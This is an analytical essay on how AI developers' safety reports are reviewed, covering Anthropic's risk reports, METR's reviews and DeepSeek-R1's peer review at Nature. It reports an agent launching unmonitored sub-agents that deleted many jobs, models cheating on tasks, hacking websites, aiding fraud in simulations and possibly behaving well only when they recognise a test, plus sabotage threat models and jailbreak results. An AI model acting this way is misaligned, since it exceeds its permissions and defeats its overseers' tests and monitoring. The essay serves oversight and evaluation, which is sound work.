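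At least 200 employees see the final version without redactions, and staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy. This is a useful safeguard because some of those employees would know if a statement was false, but they all work for Anthropic. The trust can demand an outside review but had not done so for this report. METR did review the misalignment section in October, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

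One reviewer was an AI model, a copy of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review took 24 minutes. The model judged the misalignment section largely faithful to the internal record, but more reassuring in one place than the record justified. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an informative incident entirely when it could have given a less specific account.

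Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but it lacked the time to address the first one at greater length before publishing the report. The review was better than ordinary peer review in some ways, because the reviewer could look at internal records and the public could read its comments. However, Anthropic had built the reviewer, and no editor could require a revision.

The report also discloses mistakes that outsiders could hardly have found. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers try not to reward or penalise that reasoning during training, because a model might then learn to disguise it. Anthropic admitted that it had accidentally let the reasoning affect the scoring in about 5.1% of training episodes for its Mythos Preview model and 2.7% for Mythos 5.

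In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without monitoring, and staff found out only after one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs. As rud.is points out, the company can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

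### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic's most serious disclosure was about classifiers, the automated filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not block anything on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

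The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of conversations the classifiers would have flagged, so staff who checked the usual records would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, published while the gap was still open, rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible". In August the company wrote that it had not considered the contractor platforms in February, and that it now thought the risk at that time had been "low". This is much like a journal correction, except that the company itself found the error, judged how much it mattered and wrote the correction.

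Anthropic also investigated the consequences by having another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers out of a model. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

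Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That seems plausible, but Anthropic also wrote that before April 2026 somebody planning an attack could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its contractors. That person's conversations would have been among the red-teaming conversations, and staff read only a sample of those. A reviewer of the August report could have noticed this from the text and asked Anthropic to read the rest.

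The gap itself would have been much harder to find in February. Anthropic's report then listed real-time classifiers among its protections, along with manual vetting of users exempt from them. A reviewer might have asked for a list of all traffic that bypassed the classifiers, and employees might have discovered the problem while compiling it. But Anthropic's staff had not noticed the problem, so even a reviewer with full access to them could have received an honest but wrong answer.

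Anthropic warned of "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Thezvi considers the disclosures mildly good news if they include most of the serious failures and bad news if they are a small selection, but readers can't tell which is the case.

Members of Congress have had the same difficulty. Before the August report, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude hacked real websites. In the *anthropic follow up letter*, the Office of Rep. Casar complains that the company had not fully explained which models and what period the review covered, or whether it could now rule out other incidents. A journal editor could have refused to publish the review until Anthropic answered these questions.

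### Company research blogs and Distill

Some of the developers' research pages look more like journals. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has posted long illustrated papers on its Transformer Circuits Thread since 2021. The site has no independent editor. For a 2022 paper on how a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, the team invited outside researchers to comment and published their remarks with the paper. This gave readers some idea of what other experts thought, though the team had chosen them.

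The site's style comes from *Distill*, an online machine learning journal. Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, launched it with others in 2017. *Distill* charged neither readers nor authors, sent papers to reviewers and published many of the reviews, so it was close to what an AI developer would need. Its volunteer editors put it on hiatus in 2021. They were burned out and had come to doubt that running a journal was better than encouraging authors to publish their own work.

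They may have been right about the kind of research *Distill* published, since other researchers could often check an explanation on the same networks. A risk report is much harder for outsiders to check.

Anthropic also has an Alignment Science Blog, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable ones. Anthropic's blog came closest to peer review in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might undermine its work. Two colleagues named in the post reviewed the report internally, and METR reviewed it externally. Anthropic published both reviews, and the authors edited the report in response.

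Outsiders can also be authors on the blog. A 2026 post by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describes simulations in which models from several companies sabotaged code or helped with fraud. One of its five authors works for the UK AI Security Institute, and two are from Anthropic. But Anthropic owns the blog and decides what to publish, and a researcher whose paper it turned down would have no editor to appeal to.

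### Why developers publish their own reports

The most obvious reason for developers to publish their own reports is speed. Journal review usually takes months, and by then a developer may have replaced the model. Even without a journal's delay, Anthropic's August report covered only the period up to 15 July, so it left out Claude Opus 5, which came out soon afterwards. Quick publication can also help other companies. Anthropic says it discloses its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps, and it would be foolish to delay such warnings for peer review.

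This is a good reason to publish a system card or an incident report without waiting for a journal, though reviewers could still assess it afterwards. It is a weaker reason to publish a risk report before review, because risk reports come out only every three to six months. Anthropic set that schedule itself and could give reviewers a draft earlier.

Some details are also too dangerous to publish in an open access journal. In its October report on unintended actions, Anthropic did not name the organisations whose systems Claude had interfered with, both to avoid exposing weaknesses and because the organisations had asked it not to. In the August risk report, it withheld simple ways of disabling its monitoring to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

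But outside reviewers can read text that developers withhold from the public. In the *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic states that it showed all the redacted text to METR and to its own internal reviewers, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. The risk of publishing a detail can therefore justify redacting it from the public version, but not skipping outside review.

Developers also want to protect trade secrets, such as how they train their models. In the pilot report, Anthropic could redact commercially sensitive text if the benefit to the public did not justify revealing it. That is a reasonable test, but Anthropic had an interest in how it was applied. Readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a training method or saves the company from embarrassment.

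An outside reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement could tell the difference and say so publicly without revealing the secret. Anthropic would understandably not want that reviewer to come from OpenAI or Google, so an editor would have to look mainly in universities, non-profits and government institutes.

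## DeepSeek-R1's peer review at Nature

DeepSeek, an AI developer based in Hangzhou, has already let a journal's editors choose its reviewers. It released its R1 model in January 2025 and described it in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). On 17 September, *Nature* published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 appears to be the first major language model to go through peer review.

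*Nature* received the manuscript in February and accepted it in July, after eight referees reviewed it. The journal also published the referees' reports and DeepSeek's replies. DeepSeek chose to make these files public, since *Nature* publishes them automatically only for manuscripts submitted on or after 16 June 2025 (Nature, 2025).

R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers a question. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training rewards the correct ones. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason this way without first being trained on worked examples. Anyone can download both models' weights, the numbers a computer needs to run them.

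### What changed between the preprint and the paper

| Subject | January preprint | September paper and supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A short account of safety training, with no safety test results | Six public benchmarks, 1,120 questions of DeepSeek's own, tests in 50 languages and tests of resistance to attack |
| Training data | About 800,000 fine-tuning examples, in two broad groups | Counts by subject, sample entries, and a statement about AI-generated text in the base model's data |
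| Training cost | Not given | $294,000, not counting the base model |
| Test questions in the training data | Not discussed | How DeepSeek filtered them out, and what the filter could miss |
| Human-like descriptions | An "aha moment" that showed the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning | A warning that R1's first-person style could win unwarranted trust |

According to *Scientific American*, DeepSeek toned down its descriptions and clarified details about training data and safety in response to the referees' comments. DeepSeek may have added the cost and the filtering details for its own reasons. It clearly did some of the safety work during the review, because it took results for four of the six public benchmarks from a Stanford website in April, two months after *Nature* received the manuscript.

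The new safety results showed that R1 gave far more unsafe answers without the filter used in DeepSeek's own online service. The filter checks a user's question for risky keywords and sends suspect conversations to a second model, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. People who download R1 don't get this filter. On DeepSeek's own questions, 25.2% of R1's answers were unsafe without the filter and 8.5% with it. When DeepSeek added jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training, the unsafe share rose to 85.9% without the filter and fell to 4.3% with it, mostly because the service refused to answer. Under the same attacks, 12.1% of answers from OpenAI's o1 were unsafe.

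The preprint did not mention this, though a company thinking of running R1 on its own computers would have wanted to know. DeepSeek now recommends that such companies add a similar filter. Its tests measured how often R1 gave an unsafe answer, but not how much the answer would help somebody trying to make a weapon, which developers try to find out with tests like SecureBio's virology questions.

The section on test questions addresses a common problem, which is that a model may remember the answers to benchmark questions it saw during training instead of working them out. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone. It concedes that this would not catch rephrased questions, so R1 may have seen questions from benchmarks released before 2024.

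DeepSeek also tested R1 on the AIME, a school mathematics competition, using the 2025 problems, which came out after the model was trained. R1 solved 75% of them, compared with 79.8% of the 2024 problems. The two years may differ in difficulty, but the small drop suggests that R1's results did not simply come from memorized answers.

DeepSeek calculated the cost figure by multiplying 147,000 hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A referee could check the multiplication but not the number of hours. The figure leaves out the roughly $6 million DeepSeek spent on the base model, and DeepSeek's cost table has no entry for its preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

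The preprint's "aha moment" was a single example in which R1-Zero interrupted itself to rethink a problem. For the final version, DeepSeek counted words such as "wait" and "mistake" throughout training and found that they became five to seven times as common. It also explained that it had given R1 a first-person style because users liked it, and that this style was not evidence of human-like intelligence.

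Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the eight referees, still wasn't satisfied. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, he says that people have described the model's outputs in overly human terms. Training rewarded everything R1-Zero wrote on the way to a correct answer, including dead ends, so he doubts that the text shows how the model reached that answer. Publication therefore doesn't mean that all eight referees endorsed DeepSeek's interpretation.

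### What the referees had to take on trust

In January 2025, news reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Such training could have given R1 much of its ability at a lower cost, and the question of whether DeepSeek had done this came up in the review.

DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model was trained on web pages, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not intentionally included OpenAI's synthetic data in the last phase of that training.

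DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so the denial rests largely on the company's word. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the AI company Hugging Face, said it was impossible to be completely sure. Tunstall was more confident that DeepSeek's method could work without OpenAI's examples, because other laboratories had tried to replicate it and got good results.

DeepSeek offered similar evidence of its own. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1. The small model could not have learned from o1's reasoning, yet after this training it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. This is good evidence that DeepSeek did not need o1's outputs to make the method work, but it does not rule out that DeepSeek used them for R1.

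Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That is probably fair, since journals rarely investigate whether authors are telling the truth about their raw materials. A referee of a safety report would be in much the same position if a developer said it had run no other tests.

A referee with a list of datasets could have checked DeepSeek's statements about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's statement in the supplement that its base model used only plain web pages and e-books. It also quotes a DeepSeek policy document that mentions proprietary datasets licensed from other companies. Both could be true if the licensed data went into other models or later stages of training.

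### How downloadable weights helped

The referees and anyone else could check DeepSeek's claims about how well R1 performs by downloading the model and testing it. People had downloaded it 10.9 million times by September. Kambhampati said that by submitting to review, DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand".

Public weights let readers check even small discrepancies. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, for example, was 71.0% in the preprint and 77.9% in the final supplement, and anyone can run the model on the same problems to see which figure is right. Researchers can also retrain the model, study its internal workings, or return to exactly the same version years later.

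A referee of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, could still do some of this. The Stanford website had tested Claude and o1 on the same public benchmarks as R1, because researchers can send questions to a closed model over the internet. But DeepSeek, which could test R1 with and without its filter, had to test its rivals' models with whatever filters their owners had installed. A referee would likewise need the developer's help to see what the model does when its safeguards fail. The referee would also need that help to test a model before its release, or to check that the company had not changed it during the review.

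Open weights can't show what R1 cost or how many training runs failed, and they are poor evidence of where the training data came from. They also limit what anyone can do about a bad result. The owner of a closed model can add a filter or withdraw it, but DeepSeek could not recall millions of copies of R1 after finding that most of the model's answers to jailbreak prompts were unsafe.

### Nature's case for peer review, and a critic's reply

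In its editorial *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), dated the day after the DeepSeek-R1 paper appeared, *Nature* argues that peer review is good for AI models and wants other developers to submit theirs, as DeepSeek did. When a company posts its own report, information flows only one way, but in peer review, referees can question the company through an independent editor.

*Nature* has an interest in attracting papers that make headlines, but R1's review supports its argument fairly well. The published paper came with a long section of safety test results, which the preprint lacked. Tunstall argued similarly that if developers don't share this much, "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks".

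In a 2026 commentary in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, a journal from *Nature*'s publisher, Huimin Peng of Guilin Medical University argued that the paper fell short on data documentation, safety and ethics, and questioned the peer review process. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a blog post about the commentary, Peng complains that the supplement gives the number of mathematics and coding problems but not where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it, or whether it raises bias or copyright concerns.

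The complaint is partly right. DeepSeek names some sources, including 5,151 problems from the programming site Codeforces and 2,504 from another site, AtCoder. But DeepSeek trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and it says little about their sources beyond "plain web pages and e-books". Readers cannot tell which books DeepSeek used or whether it had permission.

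Peng also objects that the safety tests were static, while real attackers adapt. DeepSeek went beyond asking harmful questions directly by using 2,232 jailbreak instructions, but these were fixed in advance, and a determined attacker would change tactics after each refusal. A referee could reasonably have asked for a test in which people tried to jailbreak the model over several days.

Peng's other main complaint is that the paper does not discuss who is responsible when the model produces something harmful. This question matters to lawmakers and to companies that use R1, but a paper about a training method can be sound without answering it. Peng recommends a standard form for documenting datasets, an ethics review by people from several disciplines, and independent audits. The standard form would be the easiest for a journal to require.

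The supplement contains more direct evidence that the reviewers missed errors. DeepSeek writes that R1 does "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behaviour. With the filter, R1 did do well, and 6.6% of its answers to those questions were unsafe. Without it, 28.9% were unsafe, the worst rate of any model in DeepSeek's table. In another passage, DeepSeek swaps the refusal rates of R1 and o1. *Nature* published the supplement unedited, but a referee could have caught both mistakes by comparing the text with the tables. The *BMJ*'s reviewers often missed similar mistakes in papers with planted errors.

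In the preprint, DeepSeek explained that R1 did worse than an earlier model on a test of Chinese factual knowledge mainly because R1's safety training made it refuse some questions. DeepSeek added that without that training, R1 could have scored over 70% instead of 63.7%. The revised paper's supplement gives the same score, but its discussion of the results omits the explanation.

The referees got a lot of useful information from a company that had no obligation to provide it, so I would not call the review as a whole a failure. They did not get enough for anyone to reproduce R1 from scratch, and readers should not take "peer-reviewed" to mean that they did. *Nature* could have refused to publish without a full account of the data, but R1 was already in use around the world, and DeepSeek might have withdrawn the paper and left the public with only the preprint.

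### Whether other developers have followed

Few developers, if any, seem to have accepted *Nature*'s invitation. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has sent a system card or risk report to a journal.

AI companies do publish other research in journals. DeepSeek's preprint cites two *Nature* papers from Google DeepMind, a 2017 paper on a program that taught itself the board game Go and a 2024 paper on solving geometry problems. Both reported advances that the company was proud of. A system card also has to report a product's weaknesses, and a developer has less to gain from letting a peer reviewer ask it to report more of them.

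DeepSeek's position was unusual too. It had already released the model's weights, so a referee could expose little about the model's behaviour that outsiders couldn't discover themselves. It was also a fairly new company facing doubts about its costs and methods, so it had much to gain from *Nature*'s approval. OpenAI and Anthropic have more secrets to protect and less need of a journal's reputation.

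### Review time and release dates

*Nature* took about five months to accept the R1 paper and two more to publish it. In that time OpenAI released o3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and DeepSeek released an updated R1. The published paper still compared R1 mainly with models from 2024. Such a delay does little harm to a paper about a training method, which other researchers may use for years, but it is a serious problem for a report meant to help decide whether a model is safe to release.

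A developer that wanted a full review like this before launch would have to keep a finished and tested model off the market for five months. Competitors would probably release something better in the meantime. Even Anthropic's risk reports, which don't depend on a launch, come out every three to six months, so a review as slow as *Nature*'s might end after the next report was out.

Referees could still influence a release if they reviewed the tests instead of the results. Suppose a developer uses the same biology test for a year and releases a new model every four months, starting on the day it submits the test to a journal. A five-month review would finish too late for the first two models but in time for the third. The developer could also submit the test before it had a model to evaluate, as researchers do with registered reports.

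A journal could also run a much shorter review of the safety results alone. Some outside testers already work with only a few weeks' access before a release. Referees who agreed in advance to work that quickly could read a draft system card and raise serious objections before the launch. They would have to leave most of the report for later. An editor would also need to recruit suitable referees months ahead, which might be easier for a specialist venue such as the Alignment Journal than for *Nature*.

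A slow review can also inform decisions after launch, at least for a closed model. The developer might add a safeguard, restrict who can use the model, or change its plans for the next one. A developer that releases open weights loses most of these options on the first day. DeepSeek's jailbreak results would have been most useful in January 2025, when companies were first deciding whether to run R1 without a filter.

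## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, the non-profit that measured GPT-5.4's abilities, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in three weeks, while *Nature* took five months to accept DeepSeek's paper. METR also read passages that the public could not. This is probably the closest an AI developer has come to sending its safety reports to independent referees. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, and in 2026 it also had the right to stop METR from publishing.

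METR has said that it runs on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although they have given it free access to those models. It therefore has less reason to be lenient than a consultant paid by Anthropic. However, much of its work depends on unreleased models and private documents, which the companies can refuse to share. It has a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic, and METR (2026) describes another project in which one of its researchers spent weeks working inside the company. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports repeatedly, whereas someone who reviews a medical paper may never deal with the same authors again.

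### October 2025: the pilot report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It argued that the models were unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning during them, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

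On 20 August Anthropic gave a small team at METR the draft, with and without redactions. It also shared its own staff's critique of the report and some data from earlier tests. METR sent back a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm or deny, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object, and it arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, which is a weak check, though that employee's account was consistent with the company's answers.

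The checklist led to METR's most useful discovery. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to disguise its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The company attributed the wrong answer to miscommunication among its staff. A reviewer is much more likely to expose an honest mistake by asking for evidence than by accepting the first answer.

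METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it still had three significant disagreements with the final report:

- A model might pursue a bad goal without writing anything about it. If training had taught Opus 4 to cheat quietly out of habit, staff who read its reasoning would see nothing wrong.
- A model might recognise a test, again without writing so, and behave well only for that reason. Anthropic's tests of its behaviour would then be worth less than the company thought.
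- Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be to sabotage safety research or poison training data, so readers could not judge whether a fairly limited model could manage it.

METR considered the first possibility unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists three and nine. Some of these 12 were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11 of the original issues. Because METR published only the final version, readers cannot see most of what Anthropic fixed.

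METR found the redactions justified on balance. They covered topics such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data, and the public version marked each one where it occurred. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added that it had privately shared an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4 compared with an earlier model. METR could not verify the estimate. When it released the review, METR also acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on good faith and that its methods would not be reliable if a developer set out to deceive it.

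### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

In its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again put the risk at very low but not negligible. METR's reviewers received the draft on 11 February for their *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and returned comments on 25 February. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR finished its work the next day. METR already knew how Anthropic structured these reports, which helped.

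METR read the full text, including five redacted passages, and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique. Its reviewers also talked to Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and asked for more information on over two dozen points. At a journal, those questions would go through an editor, and the answers might take weeks.

Because the arrangement is informal, readers cannot always tell why METR dropped an objection. Anthropic resolved some objections with private explanations, which do not always appear in the report. Anthropic once told METR that a test of the model's ability to carry out secret side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at them than the reported score suggested. This made METR a little less worried about the model but a little more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments.

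METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had two main objections to the evidence. It thought the model could probably tell that many of Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial. Without a study of how this affected the model's behaviour, good results in those scenarios were weak evidence that the model had no dangerous goals. METR also thought that Anthropic had done too little to establish the limits of what the model could do, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

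METR could compare Anthropic's account with its own tests, which few journal referees can do. It had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its software tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though the comparison is rough because its detection methods were not identical. METR knew of other minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and it inferred that there might be more.

Anthropic's revisions resolved two significant and six minor objections. One of the significant ones was that the company had treated reinforcement learning as almost the only likely source of dangerous goals, though earlier stages of training might also produce them. The problem of artificial tests remained. Anthropic also kept a sentence saying that none of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. In its review of the revised report, METR (2026) repeated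 that this overstated the result, because five of them had originally answered otherwise, but classed the problem as minor.

METR accepted all five redactions but disagreed with Anthropic on some details. Anthropic gave "public safety reasons" for one redaction that also protected the company's own security, and METR would have preferred a label that included both reasons. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of another redacted passage with little downside. It added that the redacted text had not greatly influenced its conclusions.

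### May 2026: a conclusion without enough support

The third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covers one section of the February risk report and examines the staff survey in much more detail. In that section, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, automating scientific research. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think Anthropic had supported it adequately.

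Anthropic reasoned, roughly, that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research because it could not easily take over the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. AI research was the field Anthropic understood best, and the company used it as an early proxy for other fields in which automation could be dangerous. It therefore concluded that a model that could not automate AI research was unlikely to automate those other fields.

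METR thought the proxy was probably a good one but wanted Anthropic to argue for it, ideally by comparing how close AI was to automating different sciences. It also pointed out that AI research could become dangerous before it was fully automated. If AI models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only decided what to study, progress might still speed up enormously, and Anthropic had not ruled this out.

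The claim about entry-level researchers was even weaker. Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they showed little about its limits, so the company relied mainly on the survey. It asked 16 employees whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher. Eleven chose the most reassuring answer, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

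Anthropic then contacted those five people. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote in the risk report that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

That was not quite true. METR asked about the follow-up and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and said that this person had clearly been "answering something different". METR suggested that it would be more accurate to say that 15 people, some of them after follow-up, put the chance below 50%, and one did not directly answer.

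Even 16 clear answers would have shown very little, because the lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a researcher, they would have ticked that box. Anthropic could then have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, although a 40% chance would have been alarming. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

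The follow-up could also have biased the result, because Anthropic questioned only the five people whose answers implied a higher risk, and some of the other 11 might have misread the question too. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. An employee may still find it harder to defend a worrying answer in a direct message to a colleague than to tick it on a form.

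The wording might also have influenced people's answers. Anthropic stated at the top of the form that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording and the small sample of 16 people minor problems. But even if none of 16 randomly chosen employees had thought the model could replace a researcher, up to about one in six of their colleagues might have thought so (at 95% confidence).

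METR also doubts that people can judge how AI affects their work, because experienced programmers in its 2025 trial believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. If Anthropic's employees made the same mistake, they would have overrated the model, and the survey would be more reassuring than it looks. But Anthropic did not know which way its employees were likely to err.

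METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of evidence from elsewhere. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and people had used the model for months without any credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic without this evidence. A reviewer working before the launch would not have had the evidence from months of use. If Anthropic had needed METR's approval to release Opus 4.6, METR might have had to delay the release and ask for better evidence.

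Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions this time. But the section relied heavily on material Anthropic had left out of the report, including the survey form and internal monitoring of the pace of its research. METR saw some of this material and found the public summaries generally consistent with it. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out. A reviewer who checks only the redactions can miss evidence that was never in the report, just as journals missed the antidepressant trials that companies never submitted.

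### What the reviews changed

In March and again in May, METR published two reviews, one of the risk report as METR first received it and one that took account of Anthropic's changes. It advises readers to start with the original review. Each pair comes with a list of the objections METR dropped. Readers of a journal that publishes referees' reports can also work out what changed, but they usually have to compare several documents.

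| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from receiving the material to the final review | 10 weeks | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Effect of Anthropic's changes on METR's objections | From 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9, including some new ones | 2 significant and 6 minor removed | 1 significant and 1 minor removed |
| METR's verdict on the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed, with doubts about several supporting claims | Agreed, but found the support inadequate |
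| Anthropic's control over the review | Check for confidential material | Check for confidential material, and a veto | Check for confidential material, and a veto |

The number of objections resolved is a poor measure of how much a report improved. In May, METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the survey. These changes would make the report more accurate, but they wouldn't make the survey better evidence. Anthropic would have had to run a new survey to answer METR's main complaints. The October discovery about training is a stronger example of what a review can achieve, because Anthropic learned something about its own models.

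METR wrote the updated reviews before Anthropic published the revised reports. It expected the published versions to match what it had seen or been promised, and committed to reviewing them again if any differences affected its opinions.

### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic now has written rules for this kind of review in section 3.6 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026). The rules cover much of what a journal would put in its editorial policy. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and says it will "work toward" comprehensive public reviews.

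Review is mandatory only if a risk report meets two conditions. First, it must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic believes could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in AI progress. Second, its public version must have redactions so significant that a reader could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that it does.

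METR's three reviews would all have been voluntary under this rule, because Anthropic did not consider any of the models highly capable. That judgement depends on how well a model can automate AI research, and METR found Anthropic's evidence on that subject inadequate. If Anthropic underestimated a model, it could publish a mistaken report and also conclude that no outside review was required. The second condition is questionable too, since a report can be wrong without any redactions. The authors did not know that the contractors' classifiers were off in February, so they could not have redacted that fact.

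Since April 2026, the trust has been able to get around both conditions by requesting an external review of all or part of any risk report, although the review may be private.

Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it must consult the board and, also since April, get the trust's approval. The reviewers must have significant experience with tests for dangerous abilities and know how such tests can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid. For example, Anthropic says a reviewer should not be a team whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely" on AI companies' continued cooperation. METR seems to meet this standard, since it relies on donations and publishes its own research. But the standard is easy to meet, because an organisation could get most of its income from AI companies without depending on them "entirely".

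The rules on conflicts of interest are more specific. The reviewing organisation, the people who conduct the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company, which Anthropic defines as a family or romantic relationship or a shared home. These rules are stricter than a declaration of interests because they disqualify people instead of only warning readers about them. But a former employee who had sold all their shares could qualify, and so could an old friend of the report's main author. The rules are a minimum, so the trust could turn such people down. Unlike many journals, Anthropic does not require reviewers to publish a declaration of interests, and the rules do not mention who pays for the review.

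Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Of METR's three reviews, only the one in March met that target. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have approved the report already. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the external review finished before the board and the trust consider a report, which would make it easier for both bodies to act on any criticism.

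A reviewer may read everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Every section has to go to at least one reviewer, but Anthropic may divide the report among several. Dividing it makes sense because few organisations understand both virology and computer security. But then no outsider might read the whole report, and a reviewer could miss a statement in one section that undermined another.

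The review must address four topics:

- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong the reasoning is
- where the reviewer disagrees with the main claims
- what else Anthropic could do to reduce the risks

Reviewers also report whether they accept Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions and whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements with the report, without revealing the redacted content. Journal peer review has no common equivalent, because medical papers rarely contain redactions.

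Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. In principle, this gives them more freedom than most journal referees have, because an editor can keep a referee's report private.

### Review and veto

A journal's editor can refuse to publish a paper, but no outside reviewer can stop Anthropic from publishing a risk report or selling the models it describes. A reviewer that thought a model was too dangerous to sell could only publish that opinion.

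An editor's power to reject a report would not help METR much, because the public would not see any bad news the report contained. The power to delay a model's release would be far more useful, but it would put METR under great pressure at every launch, and METR would depend on the company's cooperation to learn whether the model was safe. A government regulator with a legal right to inspect would be better placed to use that power.

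In October 2025, Anthropic checked METR's review for confidential information and made no changes. METR understood informally that Anthropic would not use the check to approve its conclusions. In both 2026 reviews, however, METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication. METR explained that the two organisations were still piloting the process, and said it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future.

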